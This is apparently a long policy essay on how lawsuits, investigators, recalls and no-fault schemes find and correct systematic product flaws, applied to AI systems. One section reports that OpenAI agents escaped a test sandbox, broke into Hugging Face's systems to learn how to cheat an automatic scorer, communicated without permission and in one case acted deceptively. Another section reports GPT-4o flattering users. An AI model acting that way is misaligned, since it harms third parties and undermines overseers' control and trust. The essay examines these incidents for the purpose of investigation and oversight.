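It took about 20 years, and a lawsuit by 555 people, to establish that the British Post Office's accounting software was faulty. The Post Office began installing the system, Horizon, in its branches in 1999, and Fujitsu ran it. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing, and the sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Many sub-postmasters recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having such problems.

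Each prosecution concerned one branch, but the evidence of a pattern was in records covering all of them. By the autumn of 2010, staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 of the more than 11,000 branches. That October, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, of theft without hearing about the bug. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. Lawyers for the convicted sub-postmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

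Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, brought the victims together, and their group sued in 2016. The Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a list of Horizon's faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office had also long denied that Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts remotely. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu, told the BBC in 2015 that its staff did so, and the Post Office admitted this during the case.

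Once the experts could read the log and the fault reports behind it, they drew up a table of 29 bugs. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs could and did cause shortfalls. He described the Post Office's position as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

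English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, so the sub-postmasters needed records that only the Post Office and its supplier could get. When a company withholds evidence, the EU's directive instead presumes that the product was defective. Disclosure was also very expensive for the sub-postmasters. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it and left the claimants with about £20,000 each.

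The most useful document in the case was the list of faults that the supplier kept for its own staff. An AI developer's equivalent would be its internal record of failures found in testing and use. An investigator should probably ask for this record before asking for any single conversation.

### Findings that stay private

Evidence that one plaintiff obtains may never reach anyone else. Under a protective order, lawyers can use a company's documents in their own case but can't show them to outsiders. In a sealed settlement, the company pays the plaintiff to keep quiet. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest product-defect cases that American federal courts had combined over 20 years, and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half.

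Settlements and protective orders can keep much of the evidence about a defect from the public for years, as they did when families sued over crashes of motorhomes fitted with Goodyear's G159 tyre. Goodyear stopped making the tyre in 2003, but the regulator did not open an investigation until 2017, and the recall came in 2022.

Companies do have legitimate secrets, and chat logs contain users' private information. Protecting both can keep useful data from people who could use it to find flaws, as the copyright suit against OpenAI shows. The court ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. That is enough to search for many kinds of failure, although a flaw that appears once in 10 million conversations would turn up only about twice. But protective orders normally restrict such material to use in the case, so lawyers looking for copied news articles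 could not pass the logs to someone studying bad medical advice.

Since 1990, a Florida law has forbidden courts to issue orders or judgments that conceal a "public hazard". A narrower rule could let lawyers give a regulator any evidence of a continuing danger, even when the rest of the file stays sealed. Plaintiffs might then get smaller settlements, because a company would have less reason to pay for silence.

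### People inside the company

An employee can reveal a document that nobody outside knew to ask for. Roll did this for Horizon, and Frances Haugen for Facebook. Both had left or were about to leave, which is common because current employees have more to lose. But former employees can have a lot to lose too. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released them from the agreements.

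California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on what has happened to their report. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI demanded that it not punish any employee for reporting unlawful or harmful activity.

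These protections leave out many systematic flaws. SB 53 would not protect an engineer at a retailer who discovers that the company's refund agent underpays customers, because the flaw is not a catastrophe and the engineer does not work for a large AI developer. Whistleblowers also can't reveal what the company has never found out.

### Making the company pay for research

Disclosure doesn't help if nobody has done the necessary study. *The Knowledge Remedy* (Lahav, 2020) addresses this problem, starting with DuPont and the toxic chemical C8. After a farmer's lawsuit revealed the pollution, local residents brought a class action over their drinking water. DuPont settled, agreeing among other things to spend $107 million on a community study by independent scientists, who began by collecting blood samples and information from about 69,000 people.

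Under the settlement, if the scientists found a probable link between C8 and a disease, DuPont had to accept in later lawsuits that C8 could cause it. If they found no link, the residents had to give up their claims. The scientists linked C8 to some of the diseases they examined, and about 3,500 people then sued.

Lahav wants judges to be able to order such studies when a company has behaved badly and nobody knows how much harm its product does. She calls this a "knowledge remedy" and cites an earlier example from 1960s Oregon, where cherry growers sued Harvey Aluminum over fumes from its plant. The company produced reassuring results from tests it had run during a month when the plant was shut. The courts made it pay for a new trial and for the growers' research into cleaner plants in Europe.

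Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who has defended manufacturers, criticizes the idea in Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*. He argues that Lahav assumes what she needs to prove, because nobody can know that a product injured people who can't show that it did. He also argues that plaintiffs can afford research. Their lawyers have funded studies in many cases, often secretly, and researchers can query existing health databases in Denmark or Sweden fairly cheaply. Where a study would take too long, he would let plaintiffs ask the company whether its product causes the harm. If the company answered no, it could not later argue that they had sued too late.

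John Goldberg, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, is more sympathetic but sees a legal problem. Courts normally grant a remedy to someone who has proved a wrong, but here the plaintiff needs the study because there is no proof yet. Goldberg thinks Lahav may really be arguing for a new right.

Schachtman's point about cheap studies is weaker for AI, because no national health database records which chatbot people use or for how long. Only the developer could easily run the necessary comparison, such as giving randomly chosen volunteers a version that flatters them less. Detecting a rise in depression from 8 to 8.2 per cent would take about 580,000 people, more than eight times as many as in the C8 project, though fewer would be needed if researchers measured mood on a scale. Someone would also have to bring a case first. One of the suicide lawsuits could lead to such a study if the family's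 lawyers made studying other users a condition of settling.

*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) takes Lahav's proposal further, arguing that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate the harms they have chosen not to learn about, as well as disclose what they know. Wagner observes that a company may find it cheaper to control what scientists know about a harmful product than to stop selling it. Such rules would help with the problem Ramakrishnan identified, that a developer's research into its product's dangers can be used against it in court. If ignorance also led to liability, a developer would gain less by not looking. But it would be hard to decide which questions a developer should have asked, since a chatbot could conceivably contribute to thousands of kinds of harm.

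### How air accident investigators work

After a plane crash, a specialist body investigates even if no one sues. Under international rules, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and it can demand documents and testimony and take charge of the wreckage.

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that the board could criticise the department's regulators. David Graham's complaint about the FDA shows why this separation matters, since the office that approved Vioxx was also responsible for acting against it. The drawback is that a separate investigator needs its own experts, who may have little to do between accidents.

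The NTSB needs fewer experts of its own because it makes the airline, the manufacturer and the unions "parties" to the investigation. The parties supply engineers who know the aircraft, but they can't send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB writes the conclusions itself. A manufacturer could still try to steer the inquiry away from its own mistakes. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the research organisation RAND warned that the prospect of lawsuits gave parties a reason to do so. The NTSB can punish a party that abuses its position. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about the Alaska Airlines investigation after the company discussed the case with journalists.

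Keeping blame out of the investigation makes people more willing to talk. American law bars anyone suing for damages from using the NTSB's report as evidence, but they can use much of the factual material behind it. Victims' lawyers therefore have to establish the cause again with their own experts.

The board publishes its findings and recommendations so that other airlines and manufacturers can learn from the accident. It can't make anyone follow the recommendations, which leaves it free to propose expensive changes without having to defend their cost. Regulators and companies adopt most of its recommendations, though sometimes very late. Around 1970, the NTSB began calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

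### Who investigated the Hugging Face incident

No body like this exists for AI, as became clear in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

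GovAI's call for more reliable "agent attribution" addresses this gap. If victims could trace an agent's actions to the company running it, they would not have to wait for that company to notice. Attribution would matter even more if the company did not want to come forward.

Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI released its own 37-page report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. The report names the security firm CrowdStrike among the outside advisers who checked its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page report on the same day.

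Three people conducted the outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them interview staff. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

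But OpenAI limited the inquiry to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt, one of the three, they could not examine related behaviour during training, which began in May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

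The investigators could not run the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, at a cost of about $400,000. They mostly used GPT‑5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. These details come from passages of the full report quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, where several readers argued that an inquiry conducted under these conditions was not independent.

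Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, corrected the public explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The attorneys general had written that the agents broke in to steal an answer key. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they feared it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive.

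OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer in use didn't run the check the agents were worried about. It attributes the incident to four tendencies: cheating to earn rewards, refusing to give up on seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

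An OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. Nobody outside the company has established whether its training caused the behaviour, or what the agents might have done in slightly different circumstances.

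A month before the reports came out, METR described what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. METR accepted that this could take months and that a quick, narrow inquiry could come first. The August report was such an inquiry, and no full investigation has followed.

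Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they propose a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, and could work with groups such as METR. It could act only when clear triggers were met, and the law would protect some confidential information. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, also recommends an investigative board for significant AI incidents. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of both serious incidents and serious near misses.

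### Explaining a flaw that appears once in millions of conversations

All these proposals start from an event like a crash, so they suit a rare severe flaw only if one case is enough to find the cause. In aviation, one case is sometimes not enough. A Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, and the NTSB could not explain it. Another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. In 1996 a third briefly went out of control, but its crew landed safely and could describe what had happened. That year investigators also chilled a rudder valve, pumped hot fluid into it and saw it jam. In 1999 the NTSB published its explanation that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the wrong way.

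People investigating AI failures have an advantage here, because they can run the same conversation again. How much this helps depends on why the flaw is rare. If a chatbot always gives a dangerous dose for one uncommon pair of drugs, asking the same question again will reproduce the mistake. If it gives that answer only once in 1,000 attempts, because models choose words partly by chance, investigators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the answer depended on something the chatbot remembered from months earlier, or on a web page that has since changed, investigators can reproduce it only if someone saved that memory or the original page.

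They can then change one thing at a time. Suppose they suspect that a hospital's instructions to the chatbot raise the rate of the mistake from one answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, about 11,000 attempts with the instructions and 11,000 without would probably show the difference. Running older versions of the model could show when the fault first appeared. None of this is possible if the developer has deleted the model or won't let anyone use it.

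Reproducing a mistake doesn't explain it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone can't show that a model meant to defy its developer, and that closer study of such behaviour has mostly found innocent explanations. The surest way to test whether some training data caused a fault is to retrain the model without it, which METR also suggests. This could be extremely expensive for a large model, so investigators may have to settle for weaker evidence, such as OpenAI's finding that unauthorised communication became more common during one of its model's training runs.

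A small-loss flaw is easier to investigate, because an investigator can put the same refund through the agent again and compare the result with what the customer should have received. An investigator can't do this for a raised-risk flaw. Of every 100 depressed users of the companion chatbot, only two or three would be extra cases, and reading the users' conversations might not reveal which ones. The evidence is the difference between groups, and testing a cause takes another comparison between groups, such as a staged release in which only the suspected behaviour changes. An AI investigator would therefore need the power to open a case based on a statistical signal, without a particular incident.

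## Correcting the flaw and checking that it is gone

Once investigators know what causes a flaw, the developer has to correct every copy in use, and somebody has to check that the correction worked. The American system for recalling cars covers both jobs, but it works better for parts that a mechanic can replace than for software.

### How a car recall works

NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, begins by screening complaints from drivers, reports from manufacturers and news stories. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints, of which 32,482 needed a closer look, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the inspector general's office that had criticised the agency's use of data in 2015. If several complaints seem to describe the same problem, an investigator rates it green, yellow or red, depending on how often it happens and how badly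 it could hurt someone. The head of the defects office then decides whether to investigate. The remaining steps are:

1. **Preliminary evaluation.** NHTSA asks the manufacturer for its data on the problem. It aims to finish within 120 days.
2. **Engineering analysis.** If the problem still looks serious, investigators inspect and test vehicles and survey owners. The target is a year.
3. **Recall.** NHTSA asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles and can order it to do so if it refuses.
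4. **Remedy.** The manufacturer has to repair or replace the faulty product or refund the owner.
5. **Monitoring.** NHTSA tracks how many vehicles the manufacturer has repaired. It can open a "recall query" if the recall seems to have missed some vehicles or the repair doesn't seem to work.

Most recalls skip the first two of these steps. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but opened only 88 investigations, often because manufacturers agreed to act after talking to the agency.

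The repair is free, but owners have to bring the car in, and many never do. Officials have usually estimated that owners bring in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of recalled cars.

The process is also slow. The auditors examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed the agency's own deadlines. Preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average, about five times the target, and recall queries for 488 days. Eleven of the 27 were still open, so the final averages would be higher. Seven of eight investigations from 2021 were also late. Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers and the time it took to reject petitions tactfully. In one case, NHTSA decided not to investigate because it thought the manufacturer was about to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the problem.

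The agency has been fairly active since then. In *Open for Business* (2025), the law firm Sidley counted 28 new investigations between mid-March and the end of November 2025, compared with 21 in the same months of 2024. Seventeen were preliminary evaluations, four were engineering analyses and four were recall queries. In 2026 NHTSA had opened about six recall queries by early November, judging by the case number of its query into Waymo's driverless taxis, RQ26006, given in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

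### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo also programs its cars not to block buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, with this software, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

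The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus as children were getting off, and the news media reported it. NHTSA had received no complaints, but it opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of that one report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been other cases.

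The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own footage. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch illegal passing. By 20 November it had found 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a car that drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

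Waymo sent new software to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the cars from putting getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of waiting for a school bus. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to contact. It filed the formal recall on 10 December, after finishing the update.

But the violations continued. The district asked Waymo to take its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), Waymo refused, and received its twentieth citation of the school year on 1 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. In early December the district provided seven buses and a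 parking lot for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In its recall report, Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the August software, fewer than the company had received in Austin alone. The cars may therefore have had several faults that led to the same violation, in which case correcting one would have left the others.

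None of the cases that Waymo linked to the software involved a crash, but the NTSB is still investigating the Austin violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its earlier evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

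This doesn't prove that the update failed. The August software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA may have had much longer to collect cases afterwards. If there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before a fix and 30 in the 30 weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

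The Austin district recorded five more violations between 20 November and mid-January, the first two months after the update. If schools were closed for three of those eight weeks, that is roughly one violation per school week, down from 1.5. But if the rate had stayed at 1.5, the chance of five or fewer violations would still have been about 24 per cent. The numbers are therefore too small to show whether the update helped, and Waymo's mileage in Austin may also have changed.

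Remote updates solve the problem of owners who never bring their cars in. Waymo updated its whole fleet in less than two weeks. But a completion rate of 100 per cent shows only that every car has the new software, so regulators also need to measure whether the cars behave differently.

### The over-agreeable version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

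The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users had responded well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls this "the wrong call" and admits that none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. Testing whether users like a model is also a poor way to find sycophancy, because people tend to enjoy agreement.

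OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. Several changes each looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas NHTSA allows itself 120 days for a preliminary evaluation.

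OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if users liked the model. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Going back to the earlier version removed the excess sycophancy but not the underlying tendency, which is still common. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement, and the models tended to give in. The test probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because it favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. According to the paper, nobody had yet established a way to train sycophancy out of a model.

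The flaw can also return after it has improved. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 models an average sycophancy score of 1.43. The score rose to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, with no statistically significant difference between 2.0 and 3.0. Anthropic's own tests, described in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), suggest a small improvement between two recent Claude models, from 1.77 to 1.60 on a ten-point scale. A developer therefore needs to repeat its tests for old flaws on each new version it releases.

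The harm done by ordinary levels of sycophancy is less clear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest or share money. Their chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for what the person was already inclined to do than against it, which made it about average in sycophancy compared with 102 other models. Even so, people with opposite initial inclinations made more similar choices if they talked to the chatbot than if they did not use one. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. These were short conversations about economic choices, so the result may not apply to someone who confides in a companion chatbot for months.

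### Choosing a correction

Retraining can remove a fault from the model itself, but it can also introduce new ones. Waymo's school-bus problem and GPT-4o's sycophancy both began with updates. Even a simple instruction can have side effects. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, the models flattered users less but became colder towards people who were upset. Retraining can also be too narrow. If a developer corrects a chatbot's answer about one dangerous pair of drugs, the chatbot may still give wrong doses for similar pairs.

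A filter is separate software that blocks certain questions or answers. It is usually quicker to add than a new round of training, but it leaves the fault in the model. If the filter recognises only a drug's chemical name, the wrong dose might still appear when someone uses a brand name or asks in another language. Reports would fall because most of the bad answers had gone, and the developer might stop looking for the rest.

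Restricting how a system is used can protect people while engineers work on a better fix. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. It kept offering rides on ordinary streets, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Austin's request to keep the cars off the road at certain hours was for a similar restriction. A developer might similarly make a chatbot refuse all questions about doses. But some users would then ask a rival chatbot, which might make the same mistake, and others would lose advice that was usually right.

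Withdrawing a version works only if there is a better one to go back to. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because it still had that version and the worst of the problem was new. If a flaw has been present for several generations, every available version may have it. Withdrawing a version can also break products that other companies built on it, so deployers may resist.

Warnings leave the fault in place and depend on users to act on them. According to David Graham, the heart attack information that the FDA added to Vioxx's label did not reduce prescriptions of the high dose. Chatbot users may take even less notice of a general message that the chatbot can make mistakes.

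Compensation matters most for small-loss flaws. Correcting the refund agent would stop new losses but would not return the five million dollars customers had already lost. The retailer has a record of every refund, so it could pay customers the difference without waiting for claims. Compensating people for a raised-risk flaw is harder, because the companion chatbot's developer could not tell which 2,000 of its 82,000 depressed users the chatbot had harmed.

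### Copies that no recall can reach

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that the developer can't change or delete. The developer also can't warn everyone who has a copy, because nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded the model. Users may also have retrained their copies and released them under new names, often with the original flaw.

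The developer can still publish a corrected version, warn users and ask the websites that host the model to remove the old one. This would help deployers who follow the news and want to fix the problem. It would do little to help a small company whose refund agent has run unattended for two years, and nothing to stop someone who prefers the faulty version from using it. Regulators might have more success if they required deployers to record which model they use and check for safety notices.

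Downloadable models have one advantage at this stage, because outsiders can run the old and new versions side by side without the developer's permission, and the developer can't withdraw the evidence.

### What would prove that the flaw has gone

Checking that a correction worked requires repeating a test that reproduced the flaw and comparing the failure rate before and after, measured as failures per conversation or per mile, for example. Someone other than the developer should check the result.

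For a rare severe flaw, a period without reported injuries proves very little. The imaginary assistant's ten serious injuries a year would lead to only about 0.6 reports, so even if the correction did nothing, there would be a 55 per cent chance of no reports in the following year. Testers should put the dangerous question to the corrected model many times. If the model used to give the wrong dose once in 1,000 attempts, then by the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without a mistake would show that the rate had fallen, and 30,000 would show that it had fallen to less than a tenth of the original. Testers should also try different wording, other languages and similar drugs, and keep some of their questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

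A small-loss flaw is easier to check, because an auditor can recalculate refunds from before and after the correction. The auditor would need about 80,000 refunds to detect a remaining shortfall of five cents, 100 times as many as for the original 50 cents, but a retailer with electronic records could recalculate every refund. The auditor should also confirm that customers have received the money they were owed.

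Testing the model's behaviour is not enough to show that a raised-risk flaw is gone. A companion chatbot might score better on a sycophancy test without making its users any less depressed, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results show that flattery and harm don't always go together. Comparing depression rates before and after the update could also mislead, since they change for other reasons. The most convincing evidence would come from releasing the corrected version to randomly chosen users first, but for a year the developer would have to leave about 290,000 others on a version it believed to be harmful. It would be easier to justify a shorter trial that measured mood on a scale, followed by a longer study of diagnoses.

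Independent checks matter because a developer may test only for the fault it thinks it has fixed. Waymo said it had validated its update before releasing it, but the Austin school district's cameras recorded its cars still passing school buses. The district could count every violation its cameras recorded, whatever the cause, without Waymo's permission. Similarly, a hospital could check a chatbot's advice on doses against its own guidelines after each update, and a retailer could audit its refunds. Most people who use a companion chatbot at home have no such institution to check for them, so a regulator would have to arrange the checks and publish the failure rates.

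## Keeping error correction going when lawsuits and accidents are few

Finding and correcting flaws takes people who keep working when there has been no recent scandal. Three cases show what can happen when lawsuits or accidents become rare. American vaccine makers have faced few injury suits since the late 1980s, New Zealanders have been unable to sue over most injuries since 1974, and airline crashes have become too rare for the industry to learn much from them.

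### American childhood vaccines

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market, and doctors feared shortages. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which moved most claims to a no-fault fund, where families don't have to prove anyone was careless. A levy on each dose pays for the fund. The levy is 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries $2.25.

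Families file claims against the government, and an official called a special master decides them. If a child develops an officially listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, the family has to show that the vaccine was probably responsible. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. A family that rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Act rules out claims of defective design.

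The Act replaced some of the information that lawsuits had produced. It requires doctors to report the injuries on the list and to record each vaccine's manufacturer and batch number. Their reports go to the national database that provided the warning about RotaShield. The Vaccine Safety Datalink later added a way to find harms that nobody reports.

But nothing replaced discovery. The manufacturer is not a party to the case, and the special master decides what evidence anyone must produce. A lawyer who suspected that a company had hidden a bad clinical trial result would have little chance of reading its emails.

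Safety doesn't seem to have suffered. During the 1990s, after most of the lawsuits had ended, American doctors switched to a new whooping cough vaccine that caused fewer fevers and seizures. Japan had been using such a vaccine since 1981, so neither the lawsuits nor the Act fully explains the switch.

The system depends heavily on the officials who interpret the data, and many of them were replaced in 2025. In June Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In July he called the compensation programme broken and promised to fix it. In August his department revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines, created by the 1986 Act and inactive since 1998. In January 2026 the CDC announced it would cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11.

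In November 2025, the head of the FDA's vaccine division told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. The claim rested on a review of reports in the national database, and the FDA did not publish the cases. Twelve former heads of the agency publicly criticised the memo. When few cases reach court, outsiders have fewer ways to test an official claim, whether it exaggerates a danger or denies one.

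### New Zealand's ban on injury suits

Since April 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return has barred them from suing for compensation. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) runs the scheme, and levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners pay for much of it. Courts can still award damages to punish outrageous conduct, but rarely do.

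Researchers disagree about whether people became less careful. In 1985 the law professor Craig Brown found no sign that replacing lawsuits with a no-fault scheme had made New Zealand's roads more dangerous. In 1989 the economist Ian McEwin estimated that the same change in New Zealand and Australia's Northern Territory had raised road deaths by about 16 per cent. New Zealand's figures are hard to interpret because the government lowered the speed limit in response to the oil crisis a few months before the scheme began.

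Hospitals look roughly as safe as those in countries that allow lawsuits. A review of records from 1998 found that care harmed patients in 12.9 per cent of admissions. Similar studies found about 17 per cent in Australia and 11 per cent in Britain, though they did not all define harm the same way.

Knowledge of hazards is harder to measure, but one scandal suggests that serious harm can stay hidden for a long time. From 1966 a doctor at National Women's Hospital in Auckland withheld standard treatment from women with early signs of cervical cancer to study how the disease developed. Some of them later died of it. Colleagues published the results in a medical journal in 1984, but the public learned of them only in 1987, from a magazine article by two journalists. The ban on lawsuits did not cause the study, which began earlier, but a lawyer might have exposed it sooner.

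The inquiry that followed led to the creation of a Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates patients' complaints. Marie Bismark and colleagues matched these complaints with the 1998 hospital records and found that only about 0.4 per cent of patients harmed by their care had complained, rising to 4 per cent when the injury was serious and preventable. In a companion study, only about 3 per cent of patients who could have claimed compensation from ACC did so. That is higher than the 1.53 per cent of negligently injured patients who sued in New York, but most eligible patients still did not claim, even in a system without lawyers or blame. In 2005 the government made it easier to claim for medical injuries, and the number of claims rose.

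ACC, New Zealand's accident insurer, can find patterns in its claims files, and the law requires it to warn the authorities when claims suggest a danger to the public. After two women injured by surgical mesh petitioned Parliament in 2014, ACC published an analysis of its mesh claims. The regulator stopped the supply of mesh for some operations in December 2017, shortly after Australia had done so. New Zealand can learn from countries that still have lawsuits, so it is an imperfect test of how well errors are corrected without them.

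Claims data also give little warning of disasters. In November 2010, when New Zealand had two mine inspectors, an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men. In the previous 48 days, workers had reported explosive levels of methane 21 times and lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times. None of those reports involved an injury, so none would have appeared in a compensation file.

### How airlines learned without crashes

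Airlines have gone furthest in learning from events that hurt nobody. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022 (Fortune, 2025). In the late 1990s the American government and the airlines set out to cut the risk of dying in a crash by 80 per cent within ten years, mainly by studying past accidents. They cut it by 83 per cent, and then had few recent crashes to study.

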